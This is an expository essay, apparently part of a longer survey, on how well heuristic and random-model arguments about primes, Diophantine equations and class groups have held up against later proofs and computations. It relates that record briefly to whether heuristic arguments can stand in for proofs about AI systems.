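*Arithmetic, enumerative induction and size bias* (Paseau 2021) shows that the direction of the bias depends on the conjecture. There are about N/ln N primes up to N, which form about ½(N/ln N)² pairs. The sums of these pairs are spread over about N even numbers, so a typical even number up to 2N is the sum of two primes in roughly N/(2(ln N)²) ways. That is about 10 ways for N = 1,000 and about 2,600 for N = 1,000,000. Any exception to Goldbach's conjecture is therefore most likely to be among the small numbers, which people have already checked. The conjecture that no odd number equals the sum of its smaller divisors holds easily for small numbers, so checking them reveals little.

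Gowers adds that mathematicians have tested much more than the conjecture itself. The random model of the primes also predicts how many ways there are to write each even number as a sum of two primes. If n is a multiple of 3 and p is a prime other than 3, then n − p cannot be a multiple of 3, which makes it more likely to be prime. Even multiples of 3 should therefore have about twice as many ways as other even numbers. Actual counts closely match such predictions. This is the physicists' kind of evidence, because the method made many precise predictions that could have failed.

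In *Enumerative Induction in Mathematics* (2024), Baker still holds that small numbers are a biased sample, but he now thinks the bias helps in testing a conjecture. Measuring 1,000 professional athletes tests a supposed limit on human strength better than measuring 1,000 people chosen at random. The numbers up to 1,000 are like the athletes, because they include most of the unusual combinations of properties that break general rules. For example, 2 is the only even prime, and 144 is the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. A conjecture that holds for all the numbers up to 1,000 has passed a severe test and gains some support, though Baker doesn't claim that the support is compelling.

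This works for exceptions that come from the peculiarities of a single number. In 1919 Pólya conjectured that at least half of the numbers up to any point have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. The conjecture held for the first 1,500 numbers but is false. It fails because a running total drifts slowly across hundreds of millions of numbers, so a severe test on the first thousand could not have caught it.

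### Where the three views part

Those who trust heuristic arguments, those who require proof and those who rely on tested predictions disagree partly about values, such as how much speed matters, and partly about five questions of fact.

A proof covers rare cases as well as common ones, whereas tests mostly cover common ones. If heuristic arguments fail mainly in rare cases, the physicists' rule gives the least protection where failures are most likely.

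Christiano and colleagues expect a thorough search for overlooked structure to take months or perhaps years. Jaffe and Quinn think people discover what is wrong with a claim by trying to prove it. In 1900 Henri Poincaré announced that a closed three-dimensional space must be a sphere if it has the same Betti numbers as one. Betti numbers count the holes of each dimension. Hirsch recounts that Poincaré took until 1904 to see that he had neglected how loops in the space combine, and to publish a counterexample.

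Baker has argued both that checks expose error in number theory and that they don't. The Goldbach and Pólya conjectures suggest that whether they do depends on how a conjecture would fail if it were false.

The recorded examples may not be a fair sample of heuristic arguments. Atiyah listed formulas that mathematicians had gone on to prove. Jaffe and Quinn say they named only exceptionally well-known and highly regarded mathematicians, whose guesses are presumably better than most. A fair comparison of heuristic arguments with proofs would also need the error rate of published proofs, which is not zero.

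The record of heuristic arguments about primes may not carry over to trained neural networks. Generations of mathematicians have searched the same primes for structure, whereas a network's weights come from one training run and its developers may replace it within months. Some AI safety researchers therefore want proofs about AI systems. Others hope that heuristic arguments will be enough, but a good record on primes supports that hope only if structure in networks is no harder to find than structure in numbers.

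## Do random models of the primes hold for rare events?

Most heuristic predictions about primes come from random models, so the record of these models is a large part of the evidence on how far to trust heuristic arguments. The best known model gave good answers about typical stretches of numbers, but mathematicians relied on it for about fifty years before one of them proved that its answers about exceptional stretches were wrong.

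### Cramér's model and the largest gap

In 1936 the mathematician Harald Cramér modelled the primes as a random set that includes each whole number n from 3 upwards with probability 1/ln n, independently of the others. The set thins out at the same rate as the primes, and many questions that are intractable for primes are easy to answer for the random set using probability theory.

Cramér wanted to know how long the gaps between neighbouring primes can be. Near x the average gap is about ln x, but some gaps are much longer. Ford (2018), in *Large gaps in sets of primes and other sequences I*, gives a short derivation. For a starting point near x, the probability that none of the next g numbers belongs to the random set is

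(1 − 1/ln x)^g ≈ e^(−g/ln x)

About x starting points lie up to x, so about x × e^(−g/ln x) of them should have an empty stretch of length g ahead. This expected number is one when g = (ln x)², very large when g is slightly smaller, and close to zero when g is slightly larger, so the largest gap should be about (ln x)². Cramér proved a precise version of this for the random set and suggested that "some similar relation may hold" for the primes.

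The data looked encouraging. Among primes above 10, the largest known gap relative to (ln x)² is the gap of 1,132 after the prime 1,693,182,318,746,371. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* (2026) reports that its ratio, 0.9206, is still the record in a search of all primes up to 4 × 10^18. At that prime (ln x)² is about 1,230. A sharper version of the argument accounts for the fact that a gap must start at a member of the set, and there are only about x/ln x members. It gives (ln x)(ln x − ln ln x), or about 1,105, within 3 per cent of the actual gap.

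### The correction factor for twin primes

Nobody took the model literally, because in the long run half the members of its random set are even, and the set contains infinitely many pairs of consecutive integers. For twin primes, the model gives only the naive estimate of x/(ln x)² pairs up to x. Pintz (2007), in *Cramér vs. Cramér. On Cramér's probabilistic model for primes*, follows Pólya in correcting this estimate for one small prime at a time.

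If n and n + 2 are both large primes, then no small prime p divides either of them. Under independence, the probability that p divides neither would be (1 − 1/p)². For p = 2, the correction is the familiar factor of 2, since n and n + 2 are either both even or both odd. For p = 3, independence gives 4/9. In fact n has to leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which has probability 1/3, so the factor is 3/4. For any larger prime, n has to avoid two of the p possible remainders, and the factor is

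(1 − 2/p) / (1 − 1/p)² = 1 − 1/(p − 1)²

The factor is 15/16 for p = 5 and 35/36 for p = 7. Multiplying the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 in turn gives 2, 1.5, about 1.41 and about 1.37, and the product over all primes converges to about 1.3203. Hardy and Littlewood had reached the same constant in 1923 by a different method.

There are 440,312 twin prime pairs below 100 million. The naive sum of 1/(ln n)² is about 333,500, and multiplying it by 1.3203 gives 440,368, which is 56 too many. Brent (2014), in *Twin primes (seem to be) more random than primes*, weighted each pair by ln p × ln(p + 2), so that the predicted total up to x is 1.3203x. At 100 million the weighted total was within about 0.02 per cent of the prediction.

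The same method gives factors for other patterns. Pairs that differ by 4 have the same factor as twin primes, those that differ by 6 have twice that factor, and those that differ by an odd number have a factor of zero. Over all differences, the factors average one. *The Poisson Tail Conjecture for primes in short intervals* (2026) explains that this is why Cramér's model still describes ordinary gaps plausibly, although it has every individual factor wrong. In the model, the proportion of gaps at least λ times the average length is e^(−λ), so about 37 per cent of gaps are longer than average and about 5 per cent are more than three times the average. In 1976 Patrick Gallagher showed that the primes have the same distribution if a strong form of the Hardy–Littlewood conjecture is true.

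### Maier's theorem

By 1985 mathematicians knew that the model was wrong about divisibility by small primes, but Pintz reports that they generally believed it was right about the number of primes in an interval. About one number in ln x is prime near x, so an interval of length (ln x)^M starting at x should contain about (ln x)^(M−1) primes. When M is greater than 2, the ratio of the random set's count to this estimate tends to 1 as x grows, with probability 1.

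In 1985 Helmut Maier proved that the primes don't behave like this. *A tyro's approach to the tilted sieve* (Freiberg, 2026) states his theorem that for every M above 1 there is a fixed η > 0 such that, however far out one goes, some intervals of length (ln x)^M have more than (1 + η)(ln x)^(M−1) primes and others have fewer than (1 − η)(ln x)^(M−1). The count in these intervals is therefore always too high or too low by at least a fixed percentage.

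The cause is sieving, which means striking out the multiples of small primes. Call a number rough if no prime up to z divides it. Every prime above z is rough. Let Q be the product of the primes up to z. Whether a number is rough depends only on its remainder after division by Q, so the pattern of rough numbers repeats every Q numbers. The pattern just after any multiple of Q is therefore the same as the pattern just after zero.

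That stretch is unusual. In the long run, about 0.56/ln z of all numbers are rough. Up to z², however, the only rough numbers are 1 and the primes between z and z², because every composite number in this range has a prime factor no larger than z. There are about 0.50 × z²/ln z of them, 11 per cent fewer than the long-run share implies. In 1937 Aleksandr Buchstab worked out how this discrepancy varies with the length of the stretch. As the stretch gets longer relative to z, the ratio of actual to expected rough numbers keeps crossing one. For any M, one choice of z therefore gives intervals with more rough numbers than expected, and another gives intervals with fewer.

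The last step is to get from rough numbers to primes. This can be done on average over intervals at many multiples of Q, though nobody can do it for a single chosen interval. A theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions shows that, over all these intervals together, each rough position is prime equally often. The intervals therefore have too many or too few primes on average, so at least one of them does too.

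Maier's theorem "astonished" both Paul Erdős and Atle Selberg, according to Carl Pomerance, whom Brent quotes. Selberg had proved in 1943, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that almost all intervals somewhat longer than (ln x)² contain the expected number of primes. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) claims a certified proof of the hypothesis, which, if correct, would make Selberg's result unconditional. Selberg's result doesn't conflict with Maier's theorem, because the intervals that Maier found are extremely rare. Granville, John Friedlander and others later found similar irregularities among primes that leave a given remainder on division by a very large number, where Cramér's model also predicts an even spread.

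The model had stood for 49 years. Pintz shows that a simpler proof of Maier's theorem could have been found in the 1930s. Anyone who had removed the multiples of small primes from the random set, an obvious step since the set contains even numbers, would have had a model in which primes and rough numbers (those with no small prime factors) are irregular in the same way. They could then have used Buchstab's result to predict what Maier found.

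### Granville's repair

Andrew Granville published this corrected model in 1995. For numbers near x, choose a limit T that is a small fraction of ln x, and discard every number divisible by a prime up to T. Each remaining number n belongs to the random set with a probability that makes up for the discarded ones:

P(n) = (1/ln n) × 1/∏(1 − 1/p), with the product over all primes p up to T

Different authors set the limit slightly differently. *A note on the Cramér-Granville model* (2025), for example, uses ln x/ln ln ln x.

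The repair changes the prediction for the largest gap. Suppose a stretch of length y = c(ln x)² starts at a multiple of Q, now the product of the primes up to T. Since T is roughly the square root of y, the calculation for z² applies, and the stretch has only about y/ln y rough numbers, where a typical one has 1.12 × y/ln y. Having fewer candidates makes it more likely to contain no members of the set, and Ford calculates the probability of this as about x^(−c/1.12). The number of these starting points is x to a power just below 1, so some of the stretches should be empty whenever c is less than 1.12. The exact constant is 2e^(−γ) = 1.1229…, where γ = 0.577… is Euler's constant. The corrected model therefore has gaps at least 12 per cent longer than (ln x)².

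No known gap comes close to this. At the record prime, 1.1229 × (ln x)² is about 1,381, but the actual gap is 1,132. The computed gaps are closer to the prediction of the model that Maier refuted than to that of its replacement. Freiberg cautions that finite data cannot decide between predictions about the long run. One reason may be that the 11 per cent shortfall in rough numbers appears very slowly. It is absent for z = 100, about 3 per cent for z = 1,000 and about 5 per cent for z = 10,000. In the search up to 4 × 10^18, ln x never exceeds 43, so the limit T is far too small for the effect to show. Ford also noted in 2018 that the smaller terms in Granville's prediction had to be worked out before it could be compared properly with the data.

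Maier's theorem refutes the model's prediction about short intervals, and so removes the best reason for believing that Cramér's constant is 1. That value could still be correct, since nobody has proved anything near it.

### Pintz's contradiction

Pintz noticed another error a few years after Maier's discovery but did not publish it until 2007. It concerns the total number of primes up to x. Give each prime p a weight of ln p, so that the total weight up to x should be about x. In Cramér's model, each number n adds to the variance of this total by

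(1/ln n) × (ln n)² − 1 = ln n − 1

Because the numbers are independent, these contributions add up, and the variance of the total is about x ln x. The total should typically differ from x by about √(x ln x).

The real primes are more regular than the model's. In 1920, sixteen years before publishing the model, Cramér proved that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, the average squared error is at most a constant times x. The typical error is then about √x, smaller than the model's by a factor that grows like √(ln x). If the hypothesis had been false, the errors would sometimes have been much larger than the model allows. The model was therefore wrong either way, and the 2026 proof shows that its errors are too large. Brent says it is unclear whether Cramér ever noticed the conflict.

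Brent tested this regularity by dividing the numbers up to 10 million into 1,000 equal blocks and comparing the number of primes in each block with the expected number. The agreement was too close for Cramér's model, which gives a probability of about 2.4 × 10^(−96) for a fit at least as good. For twin primes the probability is larger, about 4.5 × 10^(−18), but still far too small for chance. Brent and Maynard (2022), in *Counting primes*, trace the regularity of the primes to the Riemann zeta function. Bernhard Riemann found an exact formula for the weighted count of primes, with a smooth main term and one wave for each zero of this function. The waves link the positions of all the primes, and mathematicians know of no similar formula for twin primes.

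Removing the multiples of small primes does not fix the excess variance. Pintz considers every model that starts with a list of candidates, including all the real primes, and then selects from the list independently with equal adjusted probabilities. All of these models have too much variance unless almost every candidate is a real prime, which leaves hardly any randomness. In a model that gets these fluctuations right, whether one number is selected has to depend on which others are.

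This error is much smaller than Maier's, but it affects every large x on average. The two errors also go in opposite directions, since Cramér's model gives a margin of error that is too wide for the total number of primes and too narrow for short intervals.

### A sieve with random remainders

Banks, Ford and Tao (2023), in *Large prime gaps and probabilistic models*, built a random model in which the numbers depend on each other. For every prime p, they choose one remainder at random and strike out the numbers that leave this remainder when divided by p. A number n survives if it is not struck out for any prime up to about n^0.56. The same procedure produces the real primes when every remainder is 0 and the limit is √n. With random remainders, a limit of √n would leave about 12 per cent too many survivors, so they raise the limit to match the density of the primes. Hardy and Littlewood had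 already seen that different limits give different answers. They took this as a sign that such arguments were unsatisfactory, and wrote that probability is "not a notion of pure mathematics, but of philosophy or physics."

The random sieve has the factors for twin primes and larger patterns built in. Its counts of these patterns stay much closer to the Hardy–Littlewood formula than those in Granville's model, and it reproduces Maier's irregular intervals. It isn't clear whether it also removes Pintz's contradiction. Banks and colleagues prove an upper bound on its variance of the same order as the variance in Cramér's model, but this bound is too weak to show that the fluctuations are as small as those of the real primes.

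The largest gap in this model depends on a non-random problem. For an interval of length y, we choose one remainder for each prime up to about √y and remove every number that leaves that remainder when divided by that prime. The problem is to find how few numbers can be left. Many specialists expect the minimum to be about y/ln y, which would make the largest gap about 1.1229 × (ln x)², in agreement with Granville. The best proved lower bound on the minimum is smaller than y/ln y by a factor that grows with y, so much longer gaps remain possible in the model.

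Banks and colleagues also show that the ratio of the largest gap to (ln x)² would have no upper limit in their model if certain functions related to the zeta function had "exceptional zeros". The generalized Riemann hypothesis rules out such zeros. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a computer-checked proof that covers those functions. This removes one way the constant 1.1229 could be wrong, but the problem of the fewest survivors is still open.

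Another argument for long gaps doesn't assume independence. Banks and colleagues prove that gaps of order (ln x)² exist if the Hardy–Littlewood formula is accurate enough, on average, for patterns of more than ln x numbers. People have checked the formula extensively for pairs and triples, but Banks and colleagues call the assumption for such large patterns more speculative.

### Proofs since 2025

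Proofs still cover only a small part of what the models predict. For more than seventy years after 1938, mathematicians could improve only the constant in the best lower bound on the largest gap. Five of them improved its form in work that began in 2014, and Freiberg describes two further advances in 2026, both by OpenAI models. The stronger one, by GPT-6 Astra, shows that the largest gap up to x is at least a constant times

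(ln x)(ln ln x)²(ln ln ln ln x) / (ln ln ln x)²

This lower bound is smaller than (ln x)² by nearly a factor of ln x. The proofs construct long gaps by choosing a remainder for each small prime so that the resulting remainder classes together cover a whole interval. This uses structure that Cramér's model leaves out. Cramér also proved that, if the Riemann hypothesis is true, gaps are at most a constant times √x ln x, which is far larger than (ln x)².

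The corrected models predict infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2. 新智元's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra proved there are infinitely many pairs that differ by at most 186, hours after Axiom Math's AxiomProver proved a bound of 212. The models also predict that, for small η, a proportion of about η of all gaps are shorter than η times the average. *On the frequency of small gaps between the primes* (2025) proves only that the proportion is at least a constant times η^1879, which is positive but far smaller than η.

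Statements about almost all prime gaps are easier to prove. Gafni and Tao confirmed Erdős's prediction that almost every gap contains a number whose smallest prime factor is at least as large as the gap (*Rough numbers between consecutive primes*, 2025). It is still unknown whether infinitely many gaps are exceptions.

Researchers still use the repaired models where proof is out of reach. *Faster enumeration of primes* (2026) uses Granville and Allysa Lumley's version of Granville's model to study how far the number of primes in a short interval can stray from its expected value, a question it considers hopeless to analyze rigorously.

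### Whether repairs count for or against the method

Cramér's model gives the right total number of primes and, as far as anyone can tell, the right distribution of ordinary gaps. With the correction factor, it also gives very accurate counts of twin primes. In these cases the effects of small primes either cancel out or combine into a single factor that can be calculated. They don't cancel in the longest gap or the most crowded interval, because searching for these extremes selects places where the effects all act in the same direction. Such places can be very rare. With T = 19, the product Q is 9,699,690, so only about one starting point in ten million is a multiple of Q. A random sample of a few thousand intervals would probably include none of them, and Cramér's model would appear sound.

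Pintz's contradiction complicates this division because it concerns an average over all x. The model correctly predicts the average number of primes but not the average size of the fluctuations. A correct prediction of a simple average is therefore weak evidence that the model is right even about other averages.

There is a good case for counting the repairs in favour of heuristic reasoning. Granville added a known fact to the model, that small primes divide some numbers and not others, rather than adjusting a number to fit Maier's theorem. Hardy and Littlewood had used the same fact thirteen years before Cramér published his model. Once the model includes this fact, the irregular intervals follow without further assumptions. The repaired model also makes a new prediction, the constant 1.1229, and a model built in a different way points to the same value. This repair follows Tao's advanced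 heuristic as it should work, by including the known relation and presuming independence only for the rest.

However, nobody made this repair until a theorem showed it was necessary, even though everything needed for it was available by 1937 and some of the century's best number theorists relied on the model. This weakens the argument that an important relation would probably have come to light if people had looked for it. But perhaps few people looked, because the model agreed with the data and nobody had a pressing reason to doubt it.

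Granville's model also calls for caution because the limit T can be chosen freely. The model is the same as Cramér's when T = 1, but when T = √x the candidates are the primes themselves, so it agrees with every fact about them without predicting anything. Between these values, someone could raise the limit after each failure and never have to admit that the method was wrong. Cramér's conjecture has already become looser in a similar way. *Conjectural Decidability of the Skolem Problem* states it with an unspecified constant above 1, which is compatible with Granville's value and much harder to refute than Cramér's original claim.

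The repairs are good evidence that heuristic reasoning can improve once somebody finds an error, but poor evidence that a model is reliable on kinds of questions where it hasn't been tested. We shouldn't credit a repaired model with explaining the failure that prompted the repair, so its record should start from the date of the repair. On that basis, Granville's constant has neither succeeded nor failed in the 31 years since he published it, because the largest ratio found so far, 0.9206, is below both his value and Cramér's.

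## When a heuristic fails, was there structure to find?

Maier's theorem showed that Cramér's model fails on short intervals. The model failed because it ignored divisibility by small primes, which every number theorist knew about. Other heuristic arguments in number theory have also failed because they treated related things as unrelated. Some of the missing relations were already in textbooks, while others took mathematicians more than a century to find. How far to trust the next such argument depends partly on whether a careful person could have found the missing relation in advance.

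### Sums of two cubes

Fermat's Last Theorem states that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. In 1971 Paul Erdős and Stanisław Ulam published a probabilistic argument about this equation, and Christiano and colleagues work through a version of it.

Let a be the larger number on the left, so that b ≤ a. Then a^n + b^n lies between a^n and 2a^n, a range of a^n whole numbers. Exactly a of these have the form a^n + b^n, one for each b, and about (2^(1/n) − 1)a of them are nth powers. If the two properties are unrelated, the expected number of whole numbers with both is

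a × (2^(1/n) − 1)a / a^n = (2^(1/n) − 1) / a^(n−2)

The estimate depends on the sum over all values of a. For n = 4 the terms shrink like 1/a², so the sum is finite. The estimate gives a 2.8 per cent chance of any solution at n = 4, 0.14 per cent at n = 5, and 0.005 per cent for all larger n together. For n = 3 the terms shrink only like 1/a, so the sum grows slowly but without limit, and a solution should exist with probability 1.

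Corrections barely change the estimate of 2.8 per cent for n = 4. The smallest a that contributes is 6, and checking it by hand lowers the estimate to 2.3. Multiplying a solution by any whole number gives another, so only solutions without a common factor count separately, which lowers the figure to 1.4. Both kinds of number are more common near the bottom of the range, which raises it to 1.7. Fourth powers leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2. A modest number of further checks reduces the chance of a solution to about 0.01 per cent, and Fermat himself had proved that there is none.

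For n = 3 the estimate gives about one solution with a and b up to 100, two up to 10,000 and three up to a million. In fact there are none. If three were expected, a search up to a million would find none by luck about 5 per cent of the time. If we count only solutions without a common factor, the expected number is about 1.8 and the probability of finding none is about 16 per cent. Such a search would therefore not have exposed the error.

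Algebra does expose it. If a³ + b³ = c³, then

(a⁹ + 6a⁶b³ + 3a³b⁶ − b⁹)³ + (−a⁹ + 3a⁶b³ + 6a³b⁶ + b⁹)³ = (3abc(a⁶ + a³b³ + b⁶))³

So any solution generates another with about nine times as many digits, which generates a third, and so on. The estimate reached certainty by adding up infinitely many small chances, one for each a, as if they were unrelated. The identity shows that large solutions depend on small ones. Christiano and colleagues add that, on a much more careful analysis, every large solution comes from smaller ones in this way. If there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability falls from 1 to 0. Solutions are also related because multiplying one by a whole number gives another, but correcting for this only multiplies the sum by 0.61, so the sum is still infinite.

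This failure misled nobody. Leonhard Euler had published a proof for n = 3 in 1770, two centuries before Erdős and Ulam wrote.

### Sums of three fourth powers

In 1769 Euler conjectured that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solutions either, but by the heuristic argument there should be infinitely many, very thinly spread. There are about N³ ways to choose three numbers up to N, and about one in 4N³ of the numbers near N⁴ is a fourth power, so each doubling of N adds the same small amount to the expected number of solutions.

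The expected number grows in the same way for cubes, and faster. A crude count gives about one solution in fourth powers with d up to 422,481, compared with three in cubes up to a million. Anyone who had learned from the cubes to distrust the estimate would have sided with Euler. But Noam Elkies found solutions in 1988, 219 years after the conjecture, and proved that there are infinitely many. Roger Frye then found the smallest by computer:

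95,800⁴ + 217,519⁴ + 414,560⁴ = 422,481⁴

Elkies found solutions using elliptic curves, which are given by certain cubic equations whose known solutions can be combined into new ones. The equation for cubes also describes an elliptic curve, but in that case the structure rules out solutions. One cannot tell from the estimate alone whether this type of structure will produce solutions or rule them out.

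### Chebyshev's bias

Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run each remainder accounts for half the primes. Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that remainder 3 is usually ahead. Up to 100 it leads by 13 to 11, and remainder 1 first takes the lead at 26,861. Division by 3 shows a similar bias. *Unexpected biases in the distribution of consecutive primes* (Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan, 2016) reports that among the first million primes, 500,170 leave a remainder of 2 and 499,829 leave a remainder of 1. A model that assigns each prime a remainder by tossing a coin gives no reason to expect either remainder to lead.

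The cause is the squares of primes. The exact formulas based on Riemann's work count powers of primes as well as primes, with the square of a prime given half the weight of a prime. This combined count tends to split evenly between remainders 1 and 3 on division by 4. The squares of odd primes all leave remainder 1, so among the primes up to x, those with remainder 1 tend to fall short by about √x/ln x. The formulas also contain oscillating terms of similar size, which occasionally put remainder 1 ahead.

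In 1994, Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak showed, under two assumptions, that primes with remainder 3 on division by 4 lead for about 99.6 per cent of all x, measured on a logarithmic scale. For division by 3, remainder 2 leads 99.9 per cent of the time. One assumption is the generalized Riemann hypothesis. The other is that the frequencies of the waves have no hidden arithmetic relation to one another, which is itself a presumption of independence, like the one whose failure it helps explain.

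Part of the explanation was available much earlier, in Riemann's 1859 formula for the number of primes up to x, which included a correction for squares.

### The last digits of consecutive primes

Primes above 5 end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so two consecutive primes can have 16 possible pairs of last digits. A random model suggests that each pair should occur about 6.25 million times among the first hundred million primes. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan found that a 1 was followed by a 1 only 4,623,042 times, while a 9 was followed by a 1 7,991,431 times. All four pairs that repeat a digit occur less often than the model predicts. This bias is far larger than Chebyshev's. When the first million primes are divided by 3, each of the four possible pairs of consecutive remainders should occur about 250,000 times, but remainder 1 follows remainder 1 only 215,873 times, while remainder 2 follows it 283,957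 times.

The bias arises partly because consecutive primes must be at least 10 apart to share a last digit, and shorter gaps are common. *Some heuristics on the gaps between consecutive primes* (2011) points out that the most common gap in this range is 6, which takes a last digit of 1 to 7, for example. But short gaps become too rare among large numbers to account for the whole bias. Lemke Oliver and Soundararajan traced the rest to the Hardy–Littlewood factors for pairs of primes. These factors average one over all distances but slightly less over short ones, and the shortfall is concentrated in distances at which both primes leave the same remainder.

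For division by 3, their formula for how far a change of remainder outnumbers a repeat is

x / (4 (ln x)²) × ln(2π ln x / 3)

For the first million primes, this gives a difference of about 50,000, but the actual difference is 68,084. They expect further terms, which shrink slowly, to matter at this size. For last digits, the main term predicts that repeats are about 22 per cent rarer than the random model suggests near a billion, and still about 3.5 per cent rarer near 10^100. In the limit, every pair has an equal share, as the random model suggests, but the model is inaccurate over the whole range anyone will ever check.

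The Hardy–Littlewood factors date from 1923. In a 1977 paper, Stanisław Knapowski and Pál Turán guessed that the patterns of remainders that consecutive primes leave when divided by 4 were not equally probable. They also suggested that two consecutive primes of the form 4n + 1 become vanishingly rare, which Maynard's later work refuted. Chung-Ming Ko published counts showing the bias in 2002. Avner Ash and three colleagues began to explain it from the Hardy–Littlewood conjectures in 2011, but they couldn't tell whether it would eventually disappear. The full heuristic explanation, which nobody has proved, came in 2016, 39 years after the guess and five years after the first serious attempt.

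### Class groups

Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further. A finite group called the class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails. Its size is the class number, which is 1 when factorisation is unique. Systems built from the square root of a negative number are called imaginary quadratic fields.

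In 1983 Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra proposed treating the class group as random. Setting aside the part connected with the prime 2, they gave each possible group a probability inversely proportional to its number of symmetries, meaning rearrangements of its elements that preserve its structure. An odd prime p then divides the class number with probability

1 − (1 − 1/p)(1 − 1/p²)(1 − 1/p³)…

The heuristics predict that 3 divides 44 per cent of the class numbers, and the tables showed 43. For 5, the prediction is 24 per cent, and the tables showed 23.5. If class numbers were like random whole numbers, the figures would be 33 and 20 per cent. *Recent Progress around Cohen-Lenstra Heuristics* (Ellenberg, 2026) explains that such tables inspired the heuristics, so the match is not an independent test. It is still impressive that one rule with no adjustable parameters fits both primes.

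Cohen and Lenstra dealt with two complications before publishing. They left out the prime 2 because Gauss had shown that the 2-part of the class group grows with the number of primes dividing the number under the square root. For square roots of positive numbers, the tables didn't fit the simple rule, so Cohen and Lenstra also divided each group's probability by the size of the group. Benedict Gross gave a reason for this.

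In 1987 Cohen and Jacques Martinet extended the predictions to many more kinds of field. In 2008 Gunter Malle published extensive computations for fields built on top of one that contains the cube roots of unity, the three numbers whose cube is 1. The 3-parts of their class groups did not follow the prediction. Ellenberg explains why using function fields, a geometric counterpart of number fields. In function fields, the roots of unity give rise to a pairing of the 3-part with itself, which forces the 3-part to have an even number of independent generators, a restriction that a purely random group does not have. Will Sawin and Melanie Wood worked out a convincing general correction in 2023.

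*On class groups of random number fields* (Bartel and Lenstra, 2018) disproved the extended predictions in two further ways. The simpler example uses cyclic quartic fields, which have degree four and each contain exactly one quadratic field. The heuristics predict that in 84.02 per cent of cases 3 does not divide the class number of this quadratic field, but the true figure is 99.14 per cent.

The error comes from the order of counting. Mathematicians usually list fields by discriminant, a whole number that measures a field's size. Bartel and Lenstra's formula implies that, in this order, about 37 per cent of cyclic quartic fields contain √5 and about 15 per cent contain √2. The quadratic fields generated by these roots both have class number 1. The smallest quadratic field of this type with a class number divisible by 3 has discriminant 229, and only about 0.14 per cent of the quartic fields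 contain it. The average therefore mostly reflects a few small quadratic fields. Bartel and Lenstra propose ordering fields by the product of the primes that ramify in them, because no single smaller field then appears in a positive proportion of the list.

Their other disproof concerns predictions about infinitely many primes at once. For one family of fields, the heuristic predicts that an algebraic invariant is spread evenly over several values, but it provably takes the same value for every field except one. They repaired the heuristic by considering only finitely many primes at a time. In *Arakelov class groups of random number fields*, Bartel, Johnston and Lenstra (2020) proposed a further correction that removes this restriction.

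The original conjectures were also vague. They covered every "reasonable" function of the class group, but to Bartel and Lenstra's knowledge, nobody had defined "reasonable" precisely. A defender could therefore dismiss any counterexample by calling the function unreasonable. Bartel and Lenstra propose two definitions, and show that even if the fields were a random sequence, some function with a finite average would almost surely violate the prediction.

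Malle had also conjectured how fast the number of fields with a given symmetry group grows as the limit X on the discriminant rises. Malle published the precise form in 2004, and Jürgen Klüners gave a counterexample in 2005. For one group of 18 symmetries, Malle's formula predicts growth like √X, but the number of just the fields that contain the cube roots of unity grows like √X ln X. The overlooked structure was again roots of unity, and the counterexample came three years before Malle's class group tables.

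### What mathematicians have proved about class groups

Most of the successful predictions have been very hard to prove. One conjecture predicts that, for every odd prime p, the class group has on average exactly 2 elements whose pth power is the identity. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn proved this for p = 3 in 1971, before the conjecture existed. Alexander Smith has since settled the 2-part, except for the piece that Gauss explained. For function fields, Chiou's *Mathematicians make a breakthrough on Gauss's riddle, unsolved for 200 years* describes a major advance by Aaron Landesman and Ishan Levy. According to Ellenberg, their theorem confirms each predicted average of this general type for all but finitely many of the function fields considered.

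For p = 5, nobody could even show that the average was bounded until December 2026. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that on 2 December Google DeepMind posted a proof that the average is exactly 2, which a team of AI agents found under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) reports that the agents first bounded the average by a power of ln X, then by a constant, then showed that it is more than 1, and finally found the exact value. The central step was to treat an element of order 5 together with its square, which replaced a problem of degree five with two linked ones of degree three.

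This confirms a prediction 43 years after Cohen and Lenstra made it, but it doesn't confirm the 24 per cent. If 5 divides the class number, at least five elements count towards the average, and otherwise only one does. An average of 2 therefore means that 5 divides at most 25 per cent of class numbers. The percentage could be smaller if some class groups contain many such elements. A companion paper on p = 3 proves that 3 divides the class number for a positive proportion of quadratic fields, but not that the proportion is 44 per cent.

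### Available but unnoticed

In nearly all these cases, the structure was known or could have been found before anyone used it to explain the failure. Arnold Scholz had shown in 1932 how cube roots of unity relate the 3-parts of different class groups. Listing a few dozen cyclic quartic fields by discriminant would have shown that more than a third of them contain √5. Anyone with a table of primes could have counted last digits.

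However, mathematicians rarely found the structure by rereading the heuristic argument. They found Chebyshev's bias, the rarity of repeated digits and Malle's deviations in tables, while Klüners, and also Bartel and Lenstra, worked out particular families of fields exactly. The main exception is the prime 2, which Cohen and Lenstra excluded in advance because Gauss's theorem was well known. Explaining a deviation is also a separate task from finding it. Chebyshev needed only a list of primes to see the bias, but explaining it required the theory of Riemann's waves and took far longer than the months or perhaps years that ARC predicts for a thorough investigation.

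Some of these failures would have been hard to foresee, even though the repairs look simple now. In 1987, a specialist could reasonably have been expected to check whether small subfields dominate the count, and perhaps to ask about roots of unity. Expecting someone who knew only the estimate for sums of two cubes to guess that large solutions come from small ones is much less reasonable, since the results of a search up to a million would have looked like ordinary bad luck. The presumption of independence deserves more trust when people have looked for the kinds of relation that upset similar arguments and have tested the particular quantity being predicted. Extensive study of the same objects is a weaker assurance, because mathematicians had studied primes for over two thousand years before anyone published a count of how often consecutive primes repeat a last digit.

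## Do computer checks expose false conjectures?

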